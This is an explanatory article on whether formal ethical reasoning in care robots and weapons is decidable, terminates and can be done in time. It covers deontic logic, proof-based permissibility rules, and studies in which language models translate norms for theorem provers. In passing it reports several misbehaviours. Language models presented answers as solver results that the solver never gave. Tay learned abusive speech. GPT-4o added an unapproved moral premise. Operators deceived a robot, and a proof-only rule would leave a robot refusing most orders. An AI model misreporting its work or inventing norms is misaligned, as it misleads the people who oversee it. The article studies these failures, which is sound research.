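# Decidability and guaranteed termination in machine ethical reasoning

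## What it means for ethical reasoning to be decidable and to terminate

Formal ethical reasoning uses the rules of a stated logic to derive verdicts about actions from explicitly written norms and facts. The verdict is usually that an action is obligatory, permitted or forbidden. Researchers in machine ethics, the field concerned with building moral standards into machines, have studied such reasoning for vehicles, robots and weapons. Anyone who builds a program that reasons this way soon faces the mathematical question of whether it will always return an answer.

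Some logics are decidable, which means that a program exists that can take any question in the logic's language, answer it correctly and stop. For other logics, logicians have proved that no such program can exist. The difference matters for a machine that has to act, because someone who watches a reasoner run for a minute cannot always tell whether it will finish in another second or run forever.

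### From a question to a formula

Suppose a care robot brings a patient his medicine at eight in the evening and finds him asleep. May it delay the dose? For a program to answer this, someone has to write down a list of facts and an ethical code, the set of norms that the designers give the machine. A very small code might have two norms: if a dose is due and the patient has not refused it, the robot must give it now; if the patient has refused it, the robot must not give it. The facts are that a dose is due and that this patient has not refused it. The program must then determine whether "the robot may wait" follows from the code and the facts. Lyon and van Berkel (2024), in *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics*, call this sort of task duty checking: an agent works out from a base of obligations and facts which obligations bind it.

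Propositional logic is the simplest suitable notation. Letters stand for whole statements, and connectives join them: $\land$ for "and", $\lor$ for "or", $\neg$ for "not", $\to$ for "if … then". With $d$ for "a dose is due" and $r$ for "the patient has refused it", the formula $d \land \neg r$ means that a dose is due and the patient has not refused it. Because a letter has no inner structure, propositional logic cannot generalise over patients. First-order logic adds this ability with the quantifiers $\forall$ ("for all") and $\exists$ ("there is"). If $x$ and $y$ range over the people on a ward and $N(y,x)$ means that $y$ looks after $x$, then $\forall x\, \exists y\, N(y,x)$ means that everyone on the ward has someone who looks after them.

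Expressing "must" and "may" also requires modal operators, which turn a statement into one about alternatives to the present situation. Logicians call these alternatives worlds. $\Box p$ means that $p$ holds in every alternative, and $\Diamond p$ means that it holds in at least one. If the alternatives are all the ways things could go, and $g$ stands for "the robot gives the dose now", then $\Diamond g$ means that giving it is possible.

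A deontic logic is a logic with operators for obligation, permission and prohibition. The best-known is standard deontic logic, the modal logic KD. In it, $Og$ ("it is obligatory that $g$") is true when $g$ holds in every ideal alternative, meaning every alternative in which everything is as it ought to be. Permission is the absence of a contrary obligation, so $Pg$ abbreviates $\neg O \neg g$, and an action is forbidden when its omission is obligatory. The logic also requires that at least one ideal alternative exist. Obligations therefore cannot contradict one another ($Og \to \neg O \neg g$), because if $g$ and $\neg g$ were both obligatory, both would have to hold in the same ideal alternative.

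The robot's code now contains the rules $(d \land \neg r) \to Og$ and $r \to O \neg g$, and the facts are $d$ and $\neg r$. Together these imply $Og$. Waiting means not giving the dose now, so waiting is forbidden.

If the robot has no information about whether the patient refused, $\neg r$ is no longer among the facts. $Og$ then no longer follows, since the patient may have refused, but $P \neg g$, permission to wait, does not follow either, since he may not have. A designer might reasonably want the robot to treat whatever the code does not forbid as permitted. That rule works only if the program can report that a conclusion does not follow, and in some logics no program can do this reliably.

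### What "follows" means, and a table that settles it

A model describes a situation, or for modal logics a collection of worlds with their alternatives, fully enough to make every formula true or false. A formula is valid if it is true in every model of the logic and satisfiable if it is true in at least one. A conclusion follows from some premises if it is true in every model where all the premises are true. A counter-model is a model where the premises are true and the conclusion is false, and one counter-model is enough to show that the conclusion does not follow.

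A programmer can treat consequence, validity and satisfiability as interchangeable. The conclusion $C$ follows from premises $A_1, \dots, A_k$ exactly when the formula $(A_1 \land \dots \land A_k) \to C$ is valid, or equivalently when $A_1 \land \dots \land A_k \land \neg C$ is unsatisfiable. A program that can test satisfiability can therefore also test whether a conclusion follows from an ethical code.

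In propositional logic a truth table does the testing. Take a rule without deontic operators: if the patient is asleep ($s$) and the dose is not urgent ($u$ for "urgent"), the robot waits ($w$). As a formula this is $(s \land \neg u) \to w$. The one known fact is $s$. Does $w$ follow? Three letters allow eight combinations of true and false. Four of them make $s$ false and so contradict the fact, which leaves these:

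| Asleep ($s$) | Urgent ($u$) | Waits ($w$) | Is the rule true? | Counter-model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | yes | no |
| true | true | false | yes | yes |
| true | false | true | yes | no |
| true | false | false | no | no |

The second row is a counter-model because the patient is asleep, the dose is urgent, and the rule holds, but the robot does not wait. So $w$ does not follow. Adding the fact $\neg u$ rules out the first two rows, which leaves no counter-model, so $w$ follows.

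The same method works for any propositional formula. A formula with $n$ letters has a truth table of $2^n$ rows, and a program can work out each row in finitely many steps. After the last row, it can output whether the formula is valid, satisfiable or neither. Propositional logic is therefore decidable, and the truth table is a decision procedure for it.

First-order logic has no finite truth table, because its formulas have infinitely many models, some with infinitely many objects. A logic with infinitely many models can still be decidable. Standard deontic logic is an example, because every satisfiable formula is satisfied in some model whose size a program can bound in advance. No program can compute such a bound for every satisfiable formula of first-order logic.

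### Proofs, and half of an answer

A program can also look for a proof instead of inspecting models. A proof is a chain of steps, each applying one of the logic's rules. A reasoner is sound if it proves only what follows from its premises, and complete if it can prove everything that follows from them. A care robot with an unsound reasoner might "prove" a duty that does not follow from the code, while one with an incomplete reasoner might fail to prove one that does.

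A logic can have a complete proof system without being decidable. First-order logic, for example, has proof systems that are both sound and complete, so a program can list all proofs, short ones first, and check whether any of them ends in the formula in question. If the formula is valid, the program eventually finds a proof and stops with a yes, but if it is not valid, the program runs forever.

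A problem of this kind is semi-decidable, meaning that some program confirms every yes but may run forever when the answer is no. A problem is decidable if some program gives the right answer on every input and always stops. If one program confirms every yes and another confirms every no, the problem is decidable, because a computer can alternate between the two programs, one step each, and one of them must eventually stop with the answer. So if a semi-decidable problem is undecidable, no program can confirm every no.

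The terms "decidable" and "undecidable" apply to problems with infinitely many possible inputs. A single question, such as whether this robot may delay this dose, can't be undecidable in this sense, because either the program "print yes" or the program "print no" answers it correctly. A logic is undecidable if no single program can correctly answer every question in its language. A program may still quickly answer many individual questions, possibly including all those that ever arise on a given ward.

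### The halting problem

The standard example of an undecidable problem is determining whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program answers this correctly in every case. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Englert, Siebert and Ziegler, 2014) gives the short proof by self-application, which needs no mathematics beyond following a program's steps.

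Suppose there were a program $H$ that takes any program $B$ and any input $y$, always stops, and correctly reports whether $B$ halts on $y$. A programmer could then use $H$ to build a second program, $D$. $D$ takes the text of a program $B$ and runs $H$ to check whether $B$ halts when given its own text as input. $D$ then loops forever if $H$ reports that $B$ halts, and stops if $H$ reports that it does not.

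Suppose $D$ runs on its own text. If $D$ halts, then $H$ must have reported that it halts, which would have sent $D$ into its endless loop. If $D$ does not halt, then $H$ must have reported that it does not, which would have made $D$ stop. Both cases lead to a contradiction. Since building $D$ from $H$ takes only ordinary programming, $H$ cannot exist.

The proof rules out slow programs as well as fast ones, but many particular cases can still be decided. For example, a program without loops or backward jumps always halts, and a checker can verify this from the program's text. Englert and colleagues stress that any would-be solution fails on infinitely many inputs, either by making a wrong prediction or by never producing one.

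The halting problem is semi-decidable. An emulator, a program that carries out another program's instructions one by one, will detect when that program stops. If the program never stops, the emulator runs forever.

First-order validity is also undecidable. From any program and input, a logician can construct a first-order formula that is valid exactly when the program halts on that input, so a procedure for deciding validity would solve the halting problem. Alonzo Church and Turing independently proved in 1936 that no such procedure exists, answering a question David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann had posed in 1928. Whether a particular logic of obligation is undecidable too depends on how much its language can express.

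### One model or every model

Model checking, which tests whether a formula is true in one given model, is much easier than testing whether the formula is valid. For a propositional formula, the program evaluates a single row of the truth table. For a first-order formula about a ward with forty patients, it loops through the forty patients, and the loop always ends, even though first-order validity is undecidable.

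Lyon and van Berkel illustrate the difference for obligations with a small example. Their logic belongs to the STIT family (for "seeing to it that"), in which the basic statement is that an agent brings something about by a choice. Two cyclists, Jade and Kai, ride towards each other on a British road, where the law obliges both to keep left. Each can keep left or right, which makes four worlds, and they collide in the two where one keeps left and the other right. Jade's ideal worlds are the two in which she keeps left.

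A model checker can decide whether Jade is obliged to keep left with two look-ups, one for each of those two worlds. She is on the left in both, so the answer is yes. Two look-ups also decide whether she is obliged to see to it that there is no collision. In one of the worlds Kai keeps right and they crash, so the answer is no, although they would avoid a crash if both did their duty.

By contrast, to establish that a principle such as "an agent who ought to see to something can see to it" is valid, a program has to cover every model of the logic, with any number of worlds and any pattern of choices. No series of look-ups can do that, so Lyon and van Berkel derive the principle by a short formal proof instead. They draw the same contrast between their own program, which decides arbitrary formulas, and an algorithm by Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, which checks whether a given model satisfies a given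 obligation.

If machines used only model checking, someone would have to supply a model that is complete in every respect relevant to the question. A care robot that does not know whether its patient refused the dose has at least two models to consider. A conclusion follows from the facts the robot has only if it holds in every model that fits those facts.

### How hard a decidable problem can be

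Complexity theorists sort decidable problems into classes by the time or memory they require as the input grows. Five of these classes come up repeatedly in work on deontic logic.

- P contains the yes-or-no problems that some program solves in a number of steps bounded by a polynomial, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$, in the size $n$ of the input.
- NP contains the problems for which every yes has a short piece of evidence that a program can check in polynomial time, as a single row of the truth table is evidence that a propositional formula is satisfiable.
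- PSPACE contains the problems that some program solves with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
- EXPTIME contains the problems that some program solves in exponential time, meaning at most $2^{p(n)}$ steps for some polynomial $p$.
- NEXPTIME contains the problems for which every yes has evidence, possibly of exponential length, that a program can check in exponential time.

Each class contains the one before it. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem there translates into it efficiently, which makes it one of the hardest in the class. Propositional satisfiability is complete for NP. Mathematicians have proved that P is smaller than EXPTIME, so a problem complete for EXPTIME or NEXPTIME has no polynomial-time solution. Whether P is smaller than NP remains open, as Lance Fortnow wrote in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*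 (Computational Complexity, December 2026). Fortnow believes that it is, but does not expect to live to see a proof.

### Decidable, terminating, tractable, on time

Discussions of machine ethics often run together four properties that belong to different things.

| Property | What has it | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Decidability | a logic or other problem | some program always answers correctly and stops |
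| Termination | a particular program | this program stops on every input |
| Tractability | a problem | some program solves it in polynomial time |
| Timeliness | a program on a given machine, input and deadline | the answer comes before the machine must act |

If a logic is decidable, someone could write a program for it that always terminates with the right answer, but a particular program may still run forever. Proof search for STIT logics is an example. These logics are decidable, but programs usually search for a proof by starting from the formula and applying the rules in reverse, and some rules then introduce a new world each time the program uses them. One such rule expresses the requirement that every agent have at least one ideal world, and a program can apply it repeatedly without making progress. Lyon and van Berkel add a loop check, which detects this repetition and halts the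 search. They argue that an earlier method without a loop check can run forever on some inputs.

Guaranteed termination does not make a problem tractable. Stenseke (2023) illustrates this in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* with a customer at a salad bar who wants the best combination from 30 ingredients. The customer has to consider every combination, because ingredients that taste good apart may taste awful together. The search is certain to end, but there are 1,073,741,823 combinations, and at one per second it takes about 34 years. A truth table grows in the same way, because each additional letter doubles the number of rows. At a billion rows a second, a table for 50 letters takes 13 days and one for 60 letters takes more than 36 years. Better methods exist, but nobody has found one that runs in polynomial time on every formula.

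Even a tractable problem can take a machine too long to solve by a deadline, because tractability describes how the work grows with the input, not how long it takes on a particular machine. Suppose a hospital system has to compare every pair among ten million records before it can clear a drug. The number of comparisons grows only with the square of the number of records, so the problem is polynomial. But it still requires about 50 trillion comparisons, which would take some 14 hours at a billion a second, too long for a patient in shock.

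A better growth rate does not always help a program meet a deadline, and autumn 2026 produced an extreme example. Complexity theorists had long assumed the exponential-time hypothesis, which says that every algorithm for 3-SAT, a restricted form of propositional satisfiability, needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps on formulas with $n$ letters, for some fixed $c$ greater than zero. In October an OpenAI model refuted it, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) recounts. A Claude model independently found another refutation, published in Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Both results have computer-checked proofs. The new algorithms are faster than the hypothesis allowed, though still slower than polynomial. Using the settings in the OpenAI paper, Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that its algorithm searches exhaustively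 on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ letters and clauses. No computer's memory could hold a larger input. The refutations have changed the theory of satisfiability a good deal, but they will not make any robot reason faster.

Problems that are hard in theory can also be manageable in practice. In Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), Fortnow observed that current tools can often solve practical instances of NP-complete problems, including satisfiability, and that a proof of NP-completeness, once a reason to give up, is now a reason to try other approaches. Complexity classes describe the worst case, and the formulas from a real ethical code may be much easier. Even in first-order logic, which is undecidable, a good prover may take a fraction of a second to prove a theorem that has a short proof, though there is no general guarantee that it will answer the next question.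 Lyon and van Berkel, whose procedure is guaranteed to stop, concede that logical methods of this kind may not be the best choice when a decision must be made fast.

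## The case for formal ethical reasoning in military and medical machines

Formal reasoning can be slow, and in some logics it may never finish, so anyone who proposes it for a hospital or a battlefield needs a good reason. *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* (Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello, 2006) proposes that robots perform only actions they can prove permissible in a deontic logic that humans have chosen. The paper's argument for this rule, which researchers in machine ethics still discuss, has four premises.

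1. Robots in hospitals and in war will take decisions in which a wrong action can injure or kill people.
2. Whoever deploys such robots must know in advance that they will keep to the ethical code their overseers chose, and must be able to explain why in ordinary language.
3. People can write that code down precisely enough to express it in a deontic logic.
4. A robot that acts only when it has a proof of permissibility will keep to the code.

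Bringsjord and colleagues expected robots to operate on patients, run tests and give medicines, and noted that robots were already appearing on the battlefield. The US Department of Defense now defines lethal autonomous weapons as those that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator (quoted in Schieman, 2024, *LAWS and the Law*). Refusing to hand such decisions to machines is also a moral choice, Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) argue in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, a survey of 48 machines with some ethical theory built in. A ban on driverless cars, for example, would mean accepting the accidents that such cars could avoid.

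Not everyone accepts the high standard in the second premise. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, whose case for autonomous weapons Schieman examines, asks only that they follow the laws of war more consistently than human soldiers, who often break them. A weapon could meet that standard with a good record in trials and no proofs. Bringsjord and colleagues ask for more because a robot in an intensive care unit could be physically able to kill a patient, and they think it reckless to deploy such a robot before somebody has established that it will not.

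### How the rule works

The method starts with an ethical code written in English. Bringsjord and colleagues do not favor any particular ethical theory. A hospital could adopt a utilitarian rule for doses of painkillers and a strict prohibition on mercy killing. Its code would also list medical procedures and mark each as permissible, forbidden or obligatory in a given context. An army's code would forbid harm to non-combatants, except perhaps in very special cases.

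Engineers then translate the code into a set of formulas, $\Phi_C$. They add a set $\Omega$ of general truths that have nothing to do with ethics, for example about the order of events in time, and a set $\Phi_D$ that describes the particular place, such as the hospital's floor plan. If $a$ is the statement that the robot performs a certain action, the robot may perform it only when its reasoner has found a proof of $Pa$ from all these formulas:

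$$\Phi_C \cup \Phi_D \cup \Omega \vdash Pa$$

This rule is strict enough to forbid every option. The care robot that does not know whether the patient has refused the dose cannot prove either that waiting is permissible or that giving the dose is, although in standard deontic logic at least one of the two must be. The rule therefore forbids the robot from doing either.

When the robot cannot settle a case, Bringsjord and colleagues require it to suspend its behaviour and consult human overseers, who work through the question with an interactive prover. Because the robot waits during this consultation, its designers must have decided beforehand that waiting is acceptable, which the code itself does not establish.

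Bringsjord and colleagues also require, as a separate condition, that a robot do what is obligatory, subject to conflicts between duties. A robot whose reasoner is incomplete or just slow can obey the permissibility rule and still overlook a duty to fetch help.

Overseers also need to be able to read the proofs. Many automated provers use a technique called resolution, whose output almost no one can understand. Bringsjord and colleagues therefore chose natural deduction, in which one makes an assumption, derives something from it and then discharges it, much as mathematicians and philosophers argue on paper.

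### Why proof rather than testing

Bringsjord and colleagues give three reasons for preferring logic. First, ethicists since Aristotle have stated theories and dilemmas in declarative sentences and drawn conclusions from them by inference. Even utilitarians, who may put numbers on outcomes, state in sentences what one ought to do and defend it with arguments. Second, logic has been very successful in computer science, which grew out of it. Third, a proof justifies more trust than a series of tests, because software that has passed every test so far may still fail the next one.

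Ethicists' practice shows that people can state and criticise moral claims in a language close to logic, but a machine might behave well without reasoning in that language. Ethicists may also know more about cases than they can put into principles. In Scientific American's *Robot Be Good*, the designers of a robot that reminds patients to take their medicine observe that no set of ethical principles is universally accepted. Yet they think most ethicists would agree on what is permissible in many of the situations that a robot is likely to meet.

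The argument from trust is stronger, but a proof guarantees its conclusion only if its premises are true. Suppose the patient mumbles "no" and the robot's speech recogniser misses it. The robot records that he has not refused, derives an obligation to give the dose, and gives him a drug he has just declined, even though every step of the proof is correct. Contradictory premises are worse, because in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction. If one sensor reports a refusal and another reports none, and the robot adds both reports to its facts, it can prove that any action is permissible.

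An overseer who relies on the proof therefore also relies on the microphone, the camera and the translation of the code, and the evidence that these work correctly comes largely from tests. A correct prover is useful because it rules out mistakes of inference, but that is much less than a guarantee of ethical behaviour.

Bringsjord and colleagues admitted three weaknesses in their method. First, their conditions assume that nobody has yet done wrong, whereas robots will work with people who neglect their duties. Standard deontic logic can run into contradictions when describing what someone ought to do after a violation. Second, reasoning in expressive logics takes time, although they estimated that a given domain would need at most four million formulas and thought provers could already handle that many fast enough. Third, the method is useless where people cannot formulate an ethical code,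 and they recommended that nobody build robots for life-or-death situations of that kind.

### Can anyone write the code down?

The laws of war are already written down, so war should be a favourable case for the third premise. But Schieman, of the United States Military Academy, argues that these laws are much harder for a machine to follow than people think, and describes three difficulties.

The rules vary widely in how specific they are. A computer command such as "if the value is 1, write 0 and move the tape right" ties one exact condition to one exact act, whereas a moral rule such as "always treat people with respect" covers countless situations and specifies no particular act. Laws range between these extremes, and some permit while others prohibit. This variety alone does not prevent formalisation, since deontic logic has operators for both permission and prohibition, and first-order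 logic can state general rules. The abstract rules are the difficult ones, because applying them to a case requires more concrete rules that often nobody has written.

The second difficulty is semantic. Article 57(4) of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires the parties to a conflict at sea or in the air to take "all reasonable precautions" against civilian losses. A programmer can let $R(x)$ mean that $x$ is a reasonable precaution and $T(x)$ that the commander takes it, and write

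$$\forall x\,(R(x) \to O\,T(x))$$

The formula is correct but nearly useless, because what it requires depends on which precautions satisfy $R$. Schieman points out that the article goes from very permissive to very restrictive as the standard of reasonableness rises. What counts as reasonable also depends on the norms of the community using the word.

The remaining difficulty, which Schieman calls global reasoning, is that people rarely apply a rule alone. Article 23(b) of the 1907 Hague Regulations forbids killing or wounding enemies "treacherously". Lawyers have generally read it as a ban on assassination, which a newcomer would not guess from the wording. Rules can also conflict. The First Geneva Convention of 1949 protects medical vehicles that carry the red cross or red crescent. In counter-insurgency operations, rules of engagement have often allowed soldiers to fire on unmarked vehicles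 even when they seemed to be giving medical care, in part because fighters used such vehicles to recover weapons. To reconcile the two, a soldier or a machine has to weigh the purpose of the convention, the authority of the local rule and the enemy's tactics.

Formalisers can partly answer these problems by writing a settled interpretation into the code as another formula and by ranking rules by priority. But they cannot derive the interpretation or the ranking from the text of the treaty, so the code depends on continuing legal judgement. Schieman does not claim that the problems are insurmountable. A defender of the 2006 method could add that it needs a code for only one ward or one type of mission. That reply is more convincing for a ward with a fixed list of procedures than for a battlefield, where the enemy has every reason to create situations the code does not cover.

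### What the robot fails to notice

In *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, a direct response to the 2006 proposal, Briggs argues that even a perfect code would not be enough. Briggs deliberately makes the ethics trivial. A robot's only rule is that it must not knock down a tower of soda cans that does not belong to its operator. It is in a room with several coloured towers, and the red one belongs to someone who is absent.

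When the operator orders the robot to knock down the red tower of cans, it refuses. The operator then steers it in front of the tower and tells it to go straight, and it drives through the cans. Its ethical reasoner applied the rules it had correctly, but nobody had given it the rule that driving forward with a tower in front of the robot destroys the tower.

The designer can add that rule, but must then think of a tower hidden behind another, a tower that topples into its neighbour, and every new ability the robot acquires, such as throwing or repainting things. This is a form of the frame problem, the old difficulty in AI of getting a program to work out which consequences of an action matter without working through all of them. The robot misses consequences if it has too few rules, but adding enough rules to catch them may overwhelm it with irrelevant ones. Briggs imagines a weapons platform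 that comes under attack while it computes millions of ways its operators might be misusing it.

People can also corrupt the robot's premises by lying to it. One version of the robot accepts the operator's claim that its sensor is faulty and the red tower is really green. The next version relies on its own sensors but accepts the lie that the owner has given the operator the tower. A later version rejects everything an operator says after one unethical order, so it becomes useless to honest people who mixed up the towers. Briggs concludes that a robot has to infer what its operators know and intend.

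Briggs's robot goes straight and crashes into the tower because nothing in its knowledge forbids this. A strict reading of the "provably permissible" rule would prevent the crash, because the robot would first have to prove that going straight is permissible, and so that no protected tower will fall. Without a full account of consequences, it could not prove this and would stay where it was, as it would for almost every other order. In a hospital, such paralysis is sometimes, but not always, better than a harmful mistake.

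This undermines the fourth premise, because a robot that acts only on proofs can still break its code if its description of an action omits something the code covers. It doesn't favour learning over logic, since a robot that had learned its ethics from examples would also need to notice the tower.

### The case for learned behaviour

If a machine learns from examples, nobody has to write the code. Schieman treats this as an important objection to the demand for rule-following and has some sympathy with it, because commanders want weapons that act in accordance with the law, whether or not anything inside them represents the law. Learning also works well for tasks that written rules handle poorly. *Taking Principles Seriously* (Kim, Hooker and Donaldson, 2021) acknowledges how well trained networks recognise faces, read text and support medical diagnosis. A weapon that has to tell whether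 a soldier is surrendering needs similar skills, which no one knows how to write down as axioms.

Kim and colleagues object to a purely learned ethics on the grounds that no valid argument leads from facts alone to a conclusion about what anyone ought to do. Data record how people behave and what they approve of, including bad behaviour. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay, which was meant to learn conversation from Twitter users, after it picked up racist and misogynistic remarks from them. Better data do not solve the problem, because someone needs a standard for deciding which data are better. Studies have found that professional ethicists' moral judgements are as open to bias as other people's. Kim and colleagues infer that designers need independently justified principles, if only to evaluate the training data.

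The objection shows that data cannot justify a norm. A network trained on well-chosen examples might still behave well, and the people who write a logical code have the same biases as the people who choose examples. The advantage of a written code is that others can read it and object to it.

Schieman has a related worry that a machine trained on lawful actions would learn, at best, something close to the rule that intentionally targeting civilians is always illegal, and that nobody could confirm which rule it had learned by inspecting the machine's internals. This worry applies however capable the machine is. Schieman also described learned systems as brittle, meaning that they interpolate well between familiar cases but do poorly beyond them. But he allowed that new abilities might emerge as networks grew, and models have since become far more capable, so brittleness is now the weaker of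 his two worries.

### Combining principles with learning

Kim and colleagues take ethical principles from logic and use learning to establish the facts. They write each decision as an action plan, which states that an agent will do something for certain reasons. They then derive a test proposition from a principle and a plan, a statement that must be true for the plan to be ethical. They use observation, with or without machine learning, to determine whether it is true.

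One of the principles, generalisation, comes from Kant. If agent $a$ does $A$ for reasons $C$, then $a$ must be able to believe, rationally, that everyone with those reasons could do the same while the reasons still hold for $a$:

$$\Diamond_a\, \mathrm{Poss}\big(\forall x\,(C(x) \Rightarrow_x A(x)) \land C(a) \land A(a)\big)$$

Here $\Diamond_a$ means "$a$ can rationally believe that", $\mathrm{Poss}$ means "it is physically possible that", and $C(x) \Rightarrow_x A(x)$ means that $x$ takes the reasons $C(x)$ to justify the action $A(x)$. Suppose someone steals a watch from a shop because he wants one and can get away with it. If everyone with those reasons did the same, shops would tighten security and he could no longer get away with it. The test proposition is false, so the theft is unethical. An ambulance service that used sirens on every trip would also fail the test if other drivers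 came to ignore the sirens, and researchers can find out whether they would.

This division of labour keeps norms separate from facts, because no norm comes from the data. The translation is no easier, though, since someone still has to state the agent's reasons, and the verdict depends on how they state them. A prover also could not run the system as it stands, because Kim and colleagues use the notation of modal logic without giving rules of inference or a formal semantics. Their utilitarian principle also quantifies over predicates, so it requires second-order logic, which is even more expressive than first-order logic.

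The designers of the reminder robot in *Robot Be Good* had a program learn an ethical principle from cases that people had already judged. The resulting principle was that a care robot should challenge a patient's refusal whenever accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would severely violate the duty to promote the patient's welfare. The designers then programmed this principle into the robot. Because the learning took place at design time, people could inspect the principle before any patient met the robot.

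Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, lets an agent acquire explicit reasons during training. The thesis builds on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect rewards, and on the philosopher John Horty's treatment of reasons as default rules. A default rule creates an obligation unless a higher-priority rule overrides it.

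In a simulation, the agent has to carry a parcel across a narrow bridge. If someone is on the bridge, it has a reason not to push them off ($\delta_1$), and if someone is drowning, it has a reason to rescue them ($\delta_2$). The agent starts with neither rule. When it neglects a duty, a "moral judge", in these experiments a program with its own fixed rules, tells it the duty and the reason for it. The agent then adds the rule or changes its priorities. Through this feedback, it learned to put rescue first ($\delta_2 > \delta_1$). Separate neural networks learned how to deliver the parcel, how to reach a drowning person and which steps would push someone into the water. A filter blocked those steps unless rescue took priority.

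In 1,000 test runs, the agent always delivered its parcel. Someone ended up in the water in 631 runs, and the agent carried out the rescue every time. It pushed people off the bridge in the 44 runs in which it detected a conflict between its two duties. Many people would dispute a ranking of duties that lets a robot knock one person into dangerous water to reach another sooner. But they can see the ranking and change it, which they could not do if it were spread over the weights of a neural network.

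The experiments also exposed a gap between reasoning and behaviour. The judge treated the duty not to push as a duty to stay off the bridge while someone else was on it. The network had been penalised only for actual pushes, so it learned that it could step onto an occupied bridge as long as it pushed nobody. Both used the same obligation but different criteria for fulfilling it, and in a robot of this design, a correct proof about what is obligatory would not remove that difference.

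### Language models as translators

In 2006 Bringsjord and colleagues assumed that machines would be unable to work directly with natural language for the foreseeable future, so people would have to translate the ethical code into formal logic by hand. Language models can now produce such translations in seconds, and several groups have paired these models with theorem provers.

Farjami, Redondi and Valentino (2026), in *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, tested how much the choice of logic matters. They assembled 103 short cases, 47 of them in bioethics. Each has premises, a conclusion and an explanation that should connect them. In one case, a patient who is severely confused by fever refuses a simple, life-saving treatment, and the conclusion is that you ought to give it. A language model (GPT-4o or DeepSeek) translates the case into formulas. The proof assistant Isabelle/HOL checks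 that the formulas are well formed and the premises consistent, then tries to prove the conclusion. If the proof fails, the model receives the failed step and revises the explanation, up to three times.

The researchers ran the cases in four logics. First-order logic has no built-in rules for obligation, so the model has to add them as axioms, whereas standard deontic logic includes such rules. Åqvist's system E ranks worlds from best to worst, so it can express what one ought to do when something has already gone wrong. The logic of Carmo and Jones also separates what ought ideally to happen from what ought to happen after a violation. The table gives the percentage of cases that ended with a verified explanation.

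| Logic | All cases, DeepSeek | All cases, GPT-4o | Bioethics, DeepSeek | Bioethics, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order logic | 42.7 | 39.8 | 14.9 | 12.8 |
| Standard deontic logic | 76.7 | 77.7 | 68.1 | 76.6 |
| Åqvist's system E | 60.2 | 51.5 | 53.2 | 38.3 |
| Carmo and Jones | 61.2 | 74.8 | 66.0 | 83.0 |

Built-in rules for obligation made a very large difference in bioethics, but first-order logic did best on the ten common-sense cases, with 90 per cent for DeepSeek and 80 per cent for GPT-4o. The richer deontic logics also led to more malformed formulas, up to 19.4 per cent with DeepSeek in the logic of Carmo and Jones. Successful runs averaged 50 to 109 seconds, depending on the model and the logic.

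The researchers supplied the conclusion, and the model could add premises until the conclusion followed, so these percentages do not measure how often the system reached the right moral verdict. In the fever case, only the logic of Carmo and Jones led to a verified explanation, after GPT-4o had added a sentence giving precedence to the patient's wellbeing when a refusal is not autonomous. That sentence is plausible, but it is a new moral principle that no overseer had approved, and the prover would also have accepted a bad one. Farjami and colleagues state that they make no claim about how anyone should judge the cases.

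*Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) examined translation more directly, using clauses from real non-disclosure agreements. Five language models had to determine whether a statement follows from a clause, contradicts it or does neither. They answered each question directly and also translated it into first-order logic for Z3, a solver that tests satisfiability. For a robot that acts on proofs of permissibility, the dangerous mistake is to conclude that something follows when it does not. The table shows how often the models made this mistake and how often they missed a statement that does follow, as percentages of all examples.

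| Model | Wrongly "follows", model alone | Wrongly "follows", with Z3 | Missed, model alone | Missed, with Z3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.3 | 3.9 | 2.5 | 5.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12.1 | 1.1 | 9.8 | 21.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 17.4 | 8.2 | 6.5 | 18.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 25.9 | 12.6 | 1.3 | 14.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.4 | 11.3 | 4.2 | 27.3 |

Using Z3 cut the rate of the dangerous mistake by more than half for every model, which is the best evidence so far for the 2006 rule. Some of the drop may come from translations that never ran. After three rounds of repair, 28.7 per cent of Llama's translations still did not run, but all of Claude's eventually did. Using Z3 also led to more missed conclusions. Overall accuracy rose only for Claude, from 63.1 to 74.5 per cent, and fell for the other four models.

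Wang and colleagues consider translation the main bottleneck. Models invented axioms that had no basis in the contract. When asked to do the solver's reasoning themselves, they often reported a definite answer as if it came from the solver, although Z3 found that the same formulas neither proved nor disproved the statement. The rate ranged from 15.3 per cent for GPT-OSS to 52.5 per cent for Qwen. A designer therefore has to take the verdict directly from the solver, never from the model's account of it. Part of the difficulty lies in the texts, since two human annotators disagreed on 19 per cent of the labels, mostly over whether a statement followed or needed an unstated assumption.

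Errors of meaning are harder to detect than invented axioms. *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification* (Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one AI agent turned articles of the European data protection law into rules with exceptions, and four others scored the result before people reviewed it. The agents did well with rules that have explicit triggers but badly with absolute rights, narrow exceptions and violations by omission. These failures came mainly from choosing the wrong abstraction, not from faulty logic. Such norms are common in hospitals and in war. The ban on targeting civilians is absolute, and a nurse or robot that forgets a dose has done wrong by omission.

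Better target languages and more checks should help. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) uses LLMs to translate legal texts into a logic that gives some rules priority over others, which suits laws full of exceptions. *Closing the Loop* (2026) treats every translation as unreliable and uses a solver to check for properties that a correct translation must have, such as never producing a negative tax bill. A hospital could similarly check that no input makes a lethal dose permissible, though such tests find only the errors that somebody thought to look for.

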